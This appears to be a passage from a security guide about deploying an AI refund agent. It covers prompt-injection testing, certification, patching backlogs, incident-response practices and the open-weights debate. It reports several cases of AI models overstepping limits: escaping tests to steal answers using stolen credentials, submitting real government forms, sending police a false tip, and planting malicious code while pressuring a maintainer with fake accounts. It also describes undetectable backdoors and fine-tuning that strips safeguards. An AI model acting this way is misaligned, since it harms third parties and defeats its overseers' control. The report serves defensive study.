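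If each attempt had kept the same chance of success, attempts would have succeeded in about 26 of the 100 scenarios by the end, instead of 34. Learning by the agents would explain the higher count, though with 100 scenarios some of the difference could be luck.

The results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. In those 87 scenarios, the attacking swarm itself ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When the swarm ran on older Gemini Flash models, Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario. A report that a model "resisted all attacks" therefore means little unless it also describes the attacker. Fraudsters will also gain access to better attackers.

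The three open-weight models fared much worse, withstanding 150 attempts in at most five scenarios. This should worry the shop, which uses a small open-weight model to read its email. The test was harsher than ordinary use in some ways. Google had switched off the defences that normally surround its models, and the unrelated tool calls were mostly harmless, whereas a model might be more suspicious of a request to send money.

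Some developers now test new defences against attacks adapted to them. *MINE* (2026) presents a defence that removes suspicious passages from a document before the model uses it. Its developers, with full knowledge of how the defence works, designed an attack that succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on another. These results are much better than most from 2025, but they come from a single attack, designed by people who presumably wanted the defence to succeed. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a more demanding method, which trains a new attacking model against each defended model.

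Limits outside the model have resisted attacks better so far. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. But Narisetty and colleagues used one weak model and one handwritten attack, and their company builds products on the same approach.

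*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, in which an AI attacker revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A check in ordinary application code, which examined each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A program can search for a known secret more easily than it can recognise a dishonest refund request, so the shop shouldn't expect its refund rules to work as well.

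### When a benchmark wears out

A public benchmark becomes less informative as developers use it. They train models on similar examples, pick the version that scores best, and may accidentally include the test in the training data. The score can then improve without the model becoming better at resisting new attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which compared fixed and adapted attacks on seven defences, warns that a defence chosen for its benchmark score can fail once an attacker optimises against it.

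The shop could make its own test unreliable within a week by tuning the agent to pass it. Suppose four of its 300 hostile emails succeed, and the team keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until all 300 fail. That result wouldn't show that the success rate is below 1%, because the team chose the new instructions to defeat those emails. It would need 300 new emails to test the revised agent. A better plan is to write 600 at the start, use half while fixing the agent, and keep the other half unseen until the release test.

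NIST also uses hidden tests, on a larger scale. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that NIST now tests volunteers' models on hidden data to reduce the risk that the models have already trained on the answers. The first three tasks involve analysing images, so the programme doesn't yet help anyone choose an AI agent to handle refunds. Hidden tests are also less open, since outsiders can't inspect the questions and have to trust whoever wrote them.

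### What a certificate can attest

A buyer who can't run these tests may ask for a certificate instead. Conformity assessment checks whether a product or organisation meets a standard's requirements. ETSI's specification for assessing systems against EN 304 223 is TS 104 216. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development, so a buyer should ask which version an assessor used.

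An assessor decides what evidence would satisfy each requirement, then examines that evidence. Some requirements are easy to check this way. For example, ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they supply, and the assessor can compare a few hashes with the files. It is harder to check that a system can withstand attacks on AI. The assessor can confirm that the system was tested with simulated attacks and read the results, but can't establish that the next attack will fail.

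A certificate can therefore show that, on a certain date, a named body found that a particular version of a system met a list of requirements. If the shop's supplier replaces the model the following week, the certificate describes a system the shop no longer uses. ETSI (2026) acknowledged this when it launched another specification, TS 104 008, saying that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing. TS 104 008 sets out a method for automated, continuing assessment.

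Buyers also need to check what a certificate covers. In October 2026, the standards body BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance, and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A performance certificate may not show that an agent is secure, because an agent that answers customers very well could still be easy to fool.

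### Paperwork or a useful minimum

Critics say that checklists reward paperwork. ETSI's wording on testing gives them some support, because its only condition is that developers test systems "as part of a security assessment process". A company can meet this condition by trying ten weak attacks and writing up the results. A competitor that hires skilled attackers will probably find more failures, and buyers who look only at the number of failures would then prefer the company that tested less thoroughly.

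Checklists do help buyers, who often have no other way to tell a careful supplier from a careless one. A buyer without security expertise can use one to reject a company that keeps no logs or cannot deliver security updates. The UK government has taken this approach with ordinary software. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI and Cybersecurity under the Spotlight*, its code of practice for software suppliers comes with a self-assessment form they can show to customers, and the government is creating a certification scheme based on the code.

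Certification against ETSI's AI standard is too new to show whether certified systems suffer fewer break-ins. Checklists seem most useful for things an assessor can see directly, such as logs, hashes and update procedures, and least useful for resistance to prompt injection. The shop can make up for some of this weakness by asking each supplier four questions about its attack tests:

- How many different attacks did the testers try?
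- How many attempts did they have at each one?
- Did they know how the defences worked?
- How many attacks succeeded?

With those answers, a supplier that reports that three of 300 adapted attacks succeeded can look better than one that reports that none of 50 attacks from a public list did, and that judgment is probably right.

### Deciding whether to release

The team should write down its conditions for release before it sees any results, when nobody is yet tempted to explain away a failure. It might require that no test produce a refund above $50 or on another customer's order, and that hostile emails succeed against the form-filling model less than 5% of the time.

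Suppose the final 300 emails make the model enter a false reason on nine forms. The refund tool rejects all nine because the courier's records show that the parcels arrived, so the agent passes the condition on refunds. The measured rate of false reasons is 3%, but with only 300 emails the true rate could be slightly above 5%, so the team can't be confident that the agent meets the condition on the model. The team can test more emails, improve the model, or record why the refund tool makes a higher rate acceptable.

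The written decision should include the versions tested, the number and kind of attacks, every known failure, and the most the shop could lose in a day, which the threat model caps at $5,000. The payments lead is better placed than the developer to sign it, because the lead will have to explain any losses. If the lead refuses, the shop can still launch the agent with the refund tool disconnected and let it answer questions about opening hours while the team keeps working.

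## Patching, monitoring and reporting after release

The shop's agent is now answering customers, but its threat model and test results describe the system as it was at release. Over the next year, researchers will probably find flaws in the libraries it uses, the supplier may replace its model, and fraudsters will have time to try thousands of emails. Secure design therefore includes plans for monitoring the agent, updating it, handling attacks and eventually shutting it down. The company that sells the agent software also has reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

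### Looking after the agent

A log helps only if somebody looks at it in time. The shop could set an alarm for when refunds in any hour exceed three times the usual amount. In their October 2026 practices for AI incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to test their monitors as well as run them. The shop can do this by sending a burst of test refunds each month and checking that the alarm reaches someone on duty.

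Code and model updates need different treatment. A patch can usually fix a memory-safety flaw in a library for good. But if a researcher finds an email that makes the form-filling model enter a false reason, retraining the model on that email may block that wording but not similar ones, and it may make the model worse at reading honest emails. The team would also have to repeat its release tests with new emails. Adding a check to the refund tool is often a better fix.

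Outsiders also need a way to report flaws. The shop's support email address is a bad choice because the agent reads messages sent there. If a researcher reports that the agent revealed another customer's address, the agent might reply as if the message were a question about delivery. If the report quotes the malicious email, the agent also reads the attack again. The shop should publish a separate email address that employees read, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

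### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

At first, using AI to look for flaws in open-source software mainly produced bad reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 because he was receiving so many poor AI-generated reports, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers have since received many more reports of real flaws. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF dates this change to spring 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing and OpenAI started similar programmes.

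Reports of real flaws take longer to deal with than bogus ones. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Poireault in August that it was receiving roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. If each takes two hours to check, the work has grown from 18 hours a month to 140, which is close to a full-time job before anyone writes a fix. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws.

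Anthropic's figures show how far fixing has fallen behind. The May figures below come from a copy of its public dashboard on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
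| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Each week over the period, maintainers patched about 23 of these flaws, while Anthropic reported about 150. At that rate of patching, the existing backlog alone would take almost four years to clear. The rate may improve, since patches take time to write, and some of the flaws will never need one.

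Candidate flaws also queue for review before they reach maintainers. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 of them, and the six outside security firms that Anthropic engaged had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic describes this human review as the bottleneck in the process. It also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without the firms' review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

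The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings, for the security company VulnCheck in September. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. A report with an exaggerated rating takes a small project time to read and can also push a more serious flaw down its list.

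The ledger and the dashboard also don't match. Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421, and suspected that Anthropic wasn't reviewing the ledger carefully. The gap may be partly because Anthropic keeps most details of a finding secret until its disclosure window closes.

Each entry in the ledger starts as a hash of the finding's details, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). When Anthropic later publishes those details, anyone can check them against the hash to see whether the company has changed them. Other companies could copy this feature.

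Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days to respond, with a possible 14-day extension if they are close to a fix. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic reserves the right to change these deadlines. Even a patch released on time creates some risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

The shop therefore needs a way to decide which fixes are urgent enough to skip its usual wait of a few days before installing new versions. The team could search its bill of materials for the affected component, then check whether outsiders can reach it and whether CISA lists the flaw as already used by attackers. If so, the team installs the fix the same day, after a short test.

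### Who helps the maintainers

Glasswing mostly gives maintainers more reports. Someone still has to write the fixes, test them and get them to users, and several newer projects are meant to help with that.

| Project | Started in 2026 | Who is behind it | Whom it is meant to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | April | Anthropic, with six outside firms reviewing findings | Maintainers of widely used open-source software |
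| Lightwell | May | IBM and Red Hat, with $5 billion in backing | Red Hat's business customers |
| Athena | June | Chainguard | Open-source projects |
| Akrites | June | The Linux Foundation, a non-profit | Open-source projects |
| Gold Eagle | July | The US government, with its existing powers and resources | Open-source projects and critical infrastructure companies |

The shop benefits most when a fix goes "upstream", into the original project, because everyone can then install it at the same time. The patches on Anthropic's dashboard are upstream fixes, so the shop gets them without joining anything. Lightwell has a narrower purpose, which Máirín Duffy of Red Hat described to Poireault as meeting the needs of the company's enterprise customers "where open-source package versions are at risk today". A bank that can't easily move to the newest version of a library would value a fix for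 the old one, but a small shop that doesn't buy from Red Hat may not get that fix when Red Hat's customers do.

Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, says banks contacted the company because they had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix. If many businesses are in that position, maintainers will hear from their users as well as from AI companies and researchers.

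Gold Eagle, a White House programme, could reduce the duplicate reports that Torvalds complained about. Its planned clearing house for vulnerabilities would involve CISA, the Treasury, the Defense Department and private companies. If ten researchers sent it the same flaw, it could pass a single report to the maintainer. It would also hold a large collection of unpatched flaws, which attackers would want to steal. The White House's promise to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before" is not a measurable target. In September, Poireault still described the clearing house as something the programme would produce.

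Companies with enough paid engineers seem able to turn AI's findings into patches quickly. In a May update on Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are selected successes, however. Glasswing has the longest record of the five projects, but so far that record consists mostly of reports. A fair comparison would count how many fixes each project gets into upstream releases and how many days that takes.

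### The Hugging Face incident and SAFE

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the models used stolen credentials and zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no patch yet) to cheat on the test by taking answers from Hugging Face's servers.

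Ten days later, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack reached a real cybersecurity company's systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) says that Google and Meta also reported escapes. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands more escapes may have happened over the summer, an estimate that is so vague partly because monitoring was poor.

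If every company keeps such failures to itself, each may have to discover the same configuration error the hard way. On 4 August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, then a week old, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. As SiliconANGLE describes the plan, it would work as follows:

1. An organisation sends the alliance details of an AI security incident, an agent's misbehaviour or a near miss through a confidential channel.
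2. The alliance analyses the report and notifies the parties affected.
3. It looks for failures that keep recurring across its membership.
4. It recommends safeguards based on that evidence.

Companies have less reason to hide an embarrassing failure if reports are confidential. But then the shop can't use the reports to look up a supplier's record before buying an agent, and outside researchers can't check whether the recommendations follow from the evidence.

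The SAFE proposal also has limited reach so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models were involved in several of the summer's incidents, hadn't joined the Open Secure AI Alliance when it published the plan. In September, the alliance still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so it wasn't yet a working service.

SAFE is mainly a way to share information, so it also doesn't replace reporting incidents to the authorities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification to a designated government body.

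### What the US agencies recommend

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists them under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. For example, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them.

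An agent's action doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident if it results from prompt injection, because an attacker instructed it. If the refund agent follows a hidden instruction in an email, the shop has an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If the agent gets around its refund limit without any attacker, that could be a control incident, since NIST, NSA and CISA list unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The shop may have to read the logs to tell which has happened.

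The only practice in the recovery stage is to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume. Hoefer describes this work as preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agent did from tamper-evident logs, finding the root cause, and writing a report on what to change. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks.

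For the reporting stage, the agencies recommend coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. They also created channels for reporting near misses, events that could foreseeably have become control incidents. A company may learn more from twenty near misses than from one accident, because the near misses show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing.

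It isn't entirely clear who should follow the practices. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to businesses that deploy them, but NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses SI to adopt them. The agencies left a common severity scale to future work, so two companies could rate the same incident quite differently.

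Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The practices are voluntary, so victims can't use them to demand answers. The organisation whose agent caused the damage also holds most of the evidence.

A case in Philadelphia supports part of this criticism. One of Anthropic's models sent the city's police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring would have helped far more than a strict deadline for telling victims, which would have saved only days.

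Candid reports also carry a legal risk. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company might therefore write down less. Legal protection for reports would encourage honesty, but if it were too broad, victims would lose the evidence they need to recover their losses.

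US policy may become stricter. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. After a May workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

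### The refund agent's first day after a suspected attack

The shop should write its own incident response plan before an incident happens. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) can help, as it covers communication with regulators and describes CACAO, an open format for response plans that software can read.

Suppose the refund alarm goes off at 9:10 on a Tuesday morning. By the time anyone looks, the agent has issued 104 refunds of $48 each, for a total of $4,992, almost the whole daily limit.

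1. **9:15: stop the payments.** The payments lead disconnects the refund tool and suspends its key with the payment provider. The agent goes on answering questions about opening hours. Nobody wipes or restarts the affected computers, because that could destroy evidence.

2. **9:30: save the logs.** The team copies them to storage that none of the agent's accounts can change. For each refund, it needs the original email with any hidden text, the customer's identity, the versions of the model and its instructions, the form the model filled in, every tool request and answer, and the delivery record that the refund tool relied on. Each entry needs a time.

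3. **10:30: work out what happened.** The emails contain no hidden instructions, and the model filled in every form correctly. The refund tool paid because the courier's records listed all 104 parcels as lost. But the courier's drivers have photographs of the deliveries, so someone has probably altered the records. If the shop hadn't kept a copy of each record, the team might have blamed prompt injection and spent the day rewriting the agent's instructions.

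4. **11:00: revoke access.** The team disables the courier connector and replaces its key. It signs out the 104 accounts and stops issuing tokens to them. It also replaces the refund tool's payment key, unless the logs clearly show that nobody reached it.

5. **By noon: tell people.** The courier needs to know first, because other shops may be losing money too. The payment provider may be able to stop refunds that haven't gone through. The agent's supplier should check its other customers. Some of the 104 accounts may belong to honest people whose passwords were stolen, so the shop contacts them by a route the attacker doesn't control. If personal data leaked, EU data protection law generally gives the shop 72 hours to notify the regulator.

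6. **End of the day: decide whether to restart.** The team adds a rule that sends refunds to an employee once a courier has reported ten lost parcels within an hour. It then replays the morning's requests on a test copy. The new rule lets ten refunds through, worth $480, and holds the other 94. The payments lead decides whether that is good enough and signs the decision.

The threat model also needs correcting. The team had made sure the courier's connector couldn't reach the refund tool, but hadn't considered that false information from the courier could trigger refunds anyway.

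### Retiring the agent

When the shop replaces the agent, it also has to delete the customer data left behind. Customers' emails may be in the logs, the backups, the test sets and the supplier's systems. If the shop retrained the form-filling model on old conversations, the weights may also retain some customers' details, so the team has to delete the retrained model and every copy of it too. This is easier if the bill of materials lists where the copies are.

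Some records should outlast the agent. A customer may dispute a refund months later, so the shop keeps the relevant log entries for a fixed period and then deletes them too.

The team also closes the agent's accounts and cancels its keys. A forgotten key to the refund tool would still work after the alarms and daily checks had stopped, and anyone who found it could issue refunds without sending an email.

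## Whether openness justifies trust in a deployed system

The shop's refund agent already depends on open tools, including SPIFFE for its identity, Cedar for its rules and garak for its tests. Suppose the agent's vendor also publishes the agent's own code and says this makes the agent trustworthy. The shop's owner can't read code, so openness can only help the owner indirectly.

### The argument for openness

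The Open Secure AI Alliance is the main industry group arguing that it does. The chip company NVIDIA launched the alliance on 27 July 2026 with nearly 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and Hugging Face. It had more than 120 by 4 August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The argument has three steps:

1. Anyone can inspect an open system, so its maker can't easily hide a flaw.
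2. Many organisations can test and improve it, and a fix that one of them finds can protect them all.
3. Users can run it on their own computers, where they control the data and no supplier can cut them off.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* illustrates the third step with Hugging Face's response to its July break-in. Closed AI tools blocked the investigation because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

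The alliance also points to code from its members, which covers most parts of an agent:

| Part of the agent | Contribution | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | HPE's work on SPIFFE and SPIRE | Lets programs verify one another |
| Permissions | Amazon's Cedar | Refuses requests that no rule allows |
| Isolation | NVIDIA's OpenShell | Limits what an agent can see and do |
| Testing | Microsoft's RAMPART | Turns past incidents into tests that run whenever the software changes |
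| Monitoring | Parts of Uber's ADR | Reconstructs what an agent did, from prompt to outcome |
| Recovery | LangChain's frameworks | Restart interrupted work from a saved state |

Several of these projects are older than the alliance, so they are poor evidence that it speeds up the work. Uber's tool has the clearest record of real use, with more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. That figure shows the tool can handle a large company's traffic, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the tool catches.

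The alliance's advocates don't claim that publishing code is enough. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) states that "openness alone does not guarantee trust", and also calls for testing, safeguards and human oversight. The case for openness therefore depends on how much these measures improve when the code is public.

### Who reads the code

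XZ is a free compression library that is part of most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In 2024, it turned out that someone had used Collin's need for help to plant a backdoor:

1. In late 2021, an account called Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes.
2. In 2022, other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share the work.
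3. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the code directly and publish releases.
4. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a malicious program inside files that looked like test data. The release package also contained a script, missing from the public code, that extracted the program and built it into the library.
5. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on those machines without logging in.

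Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first malicious release. He was measuring the speed of a different program when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. The malicious versions had reached the test editions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable editions that most servers run.

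Both sides can cite this case. Freund could trace the delay through public code and post the evidence for everyone to check, which would have been much harder with a closed product. But nobody had found the backdoor by reading the code, although anyone could have, and Freund might never have looked if the attacker's program had been a little faster.

A single case also can't show how often inspection works, because a backdoor that nobody finds never enters the record.

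### Scores instead of reading

A buyer who can't read code might rely on scores from OpenSSF's Scorecard, a free program that rates each of an open-source project's practices from 0 to 10. It checks, for example, whether a second person reviews changes and whether the project has a policy for reporting flaws.

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2023) compared these scores with the number of reported vulnerabilities in JavaScript and Python packages. The four most informative checks were active maintenance, code review, a security policy, and branch protection, which stops people changing the main copy of the code without meeting set conditions. The paper's models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in vulnerability counts, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

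Popular packages probably have better habits and also attract more people looking for flaws, which is a more likely explanation than good habits causing flaws. A package with ten users may have no reported flaws because nobody has checked it. The study therefore doesn't show that the practices fail, but it gives a buyer little reason to treat a high score as a sign of fewer vulnerabilities. Better evidence would come from counting the flaws attackers exploited in packages before and after they adopted a practice.

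An attacker can also improve some of the scores. The maintenance check rewards recent activity, so Jia Tan's regular contributions would have helped XZ's rating.

### Whether the published code is the code that runs

Even if an expert reads every line of the refund agent's public code, the shop may be running something else, just as the XZ release packages contained code that was not in the public repository.

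Reproducible builds let outsiders check that an installed program came from its published code. Normally, two people who build a program from the same code get slightly different files, because the tools insert details such as the time and the folder name. A project with reproducible builds removes those differences. An independent engineer can then build a shop's refund agent from the public code and compare the resulting file's hash with the hash of the file the shop installed. If the hashes match, the installed program came from that code.

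Rebuilding software to check a release for tampering works only if the engineer starts from the public code, not the release package. Anyone who rebuilt XZ from its release package would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, since the package contained the malicious script. Comparing the package with the public code would have revealed the script, but XZ's packages routinely contained extra files generated by its build tools, so one more didn't look suspicious.

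If the supplier runs the agent on its own computers, the shop has no file to compare. Attestation can fill this gap:

1. When the supplier's machine starts the agent, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. The shop sends a random number. The chip signs the hash and that number together, using a key that never leaves the chip, so the supplier can't reuse an old answer.
3. The shop checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then compares the hash with the one from the independent build.

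In August 2026, the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, an open specification for this kind of evidence about AI agents. AMD, Intel and Microsoft are among its supporters.

Attestation identifies the software but does not assess its quality. If the hash does not cover the settings file, a supplier could raise the refund limit from $50 to $5,000 and still pass the check. The shop also has to trust the chip's maker.

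Attestation doesn't require open code. An auditor could examine a secret program under a confidentiality agreement and publish its hash, and customers could use attestation to check that the supplier runs that version. But customers would then be relying on one auditor's opinion, whereas anyone can examine open code and offer a second opinion.

### What a model's weights reveal

A programmer can find the line that sets the $50 limit by reading the refund tool's code, but can't work out the form-filling model's behaviour in the same way by reading its published weights.

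Some backdoors may be impossible to find even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes one that works like a digital signature. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only send the model inputs has no realistic chance of finding one that triggers the backdoor. For one simple kind of network, the paper proves that even an expert with the weights and the training data couldn't tell a backdoored model from an honest one, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof doesn't cover today's language models, but it does mean that publishing weights can't guarantee, for models in general, that experts will find a hidden backdoor.

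Open weights still help the shop. Researchers can study what happens inside the model as it works. The weights also stay the same until the shop replaces them, so last month's test results still apply to the model answering customers today.

In return, the shop takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do, such as watching for misuse and replacing the model when someone finds a serious weakness. Running a shared open tool also still leaves some common points of failure, as the malware in LiteLLM showed. A company that fully controls its own servers could still install the same poisoned library as other companies.

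### The dispute over open weights

For the most capable models, the argument is more about what other people might do with the model than about whether users can trust it. More than 200 companies and organisations signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging US policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the campaign was prompted by the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model nearly as capable as the leading American models.

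The main objection is that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 retraining what was then Meta's largest chat model until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two sets of tests. The publisher can release a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people already have. The letter's signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

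They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models aren't necessarily safe, since they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also worry about a few companies controlling an essential technology. Hugging Face's experience supports the point about defenders but doesn't prove that they need open weights. The closed models failed because of their filters, and their makers could approve trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did for selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Defenders would then depend on a supplier's approval, possibly in the middle of an attack.

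Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter in a company post. He opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Testing an open model would reveal little about its safety unless the testers also tried to remove its safeguards, as attackers will.

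In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Both supporters and critics of open models can cite this estimate. Defenders who use only open models have tools that are about half a year behind but still strong. And when a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw, its maker's safeguards give everyone else about half a year before attackers can download a similar model.

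That delay is valuable only if people use it to fix flaws. At this year's pace, maintainers would use it to patch only about 650 of the more than 4,000 unpatched flaws that Anthropic has reported. More help for maintainers would make the delay more valuable, whichever side is right about open weights.

Neither side has measured whether open weights help attackers or defenders more overall. The question hardly affects the shop's choice of model, because a small model that fills in refund forms gives criminals little they don't already have.

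### Who sets the rules

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in the outcome. NVIDIA benefits when more companies run their own models, because those companies need chips. Many other members of the alliance sell security products. Alongside its technical work, the alliance lobbies policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

Companies with closed models have the opposite interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that critics such as David Sacks saw a risk of rules that would entrench the largest companies. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that was never the goal.

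Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sponsored CoSAI from the start, but none was on the alliance's membership list in late October 2026. Their reasons are only partly known. The Stack attributes Anthropic's absence to Amodei's concern about abuse of open-weight models (*Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but*). In his post, however, Amodei responds only to the open letter and doesn't mention the alliance. Google and OpenAI signed that letter after first abstaining, so opposition to open weights doesn't easily explain their absence. When the alliance launched, Muncaster (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that the three companies' reasons weren't clear.

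On 2 September, NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation promised neutral governance to support work across competing companies. This should make it harder for NVIDIA to steer the project alone, but the project still isn't independent of the industry, since the foundation's top-level members include Google and Amazon Web Services.

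The best defence of the companies' role is that they know the most. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped show how easily adaptive attacks break published defences, even though this reflected badly on AI products. Freund worked for Microsoft. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the leading model developers "need to be at the table", but that the industry also needs agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its limits.

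Vendors' expertise is a good reason to let them help draft the advice, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much security is enough, because a strict requirement could keep their own products off the market. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster that many AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate.

A buyer can allow for this bias without assuming bad faith. AMD and Intel, for example, both sell processors and support a specification for evidence that comes from hardware. Attestation may still be worth having, but the shop should ask whether a simple limit in the refund tool would protect it just as well for less money.

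### Accepting code from strangers

Open projects improve partly because strangers send them changes. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, described this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said no harm resulted.

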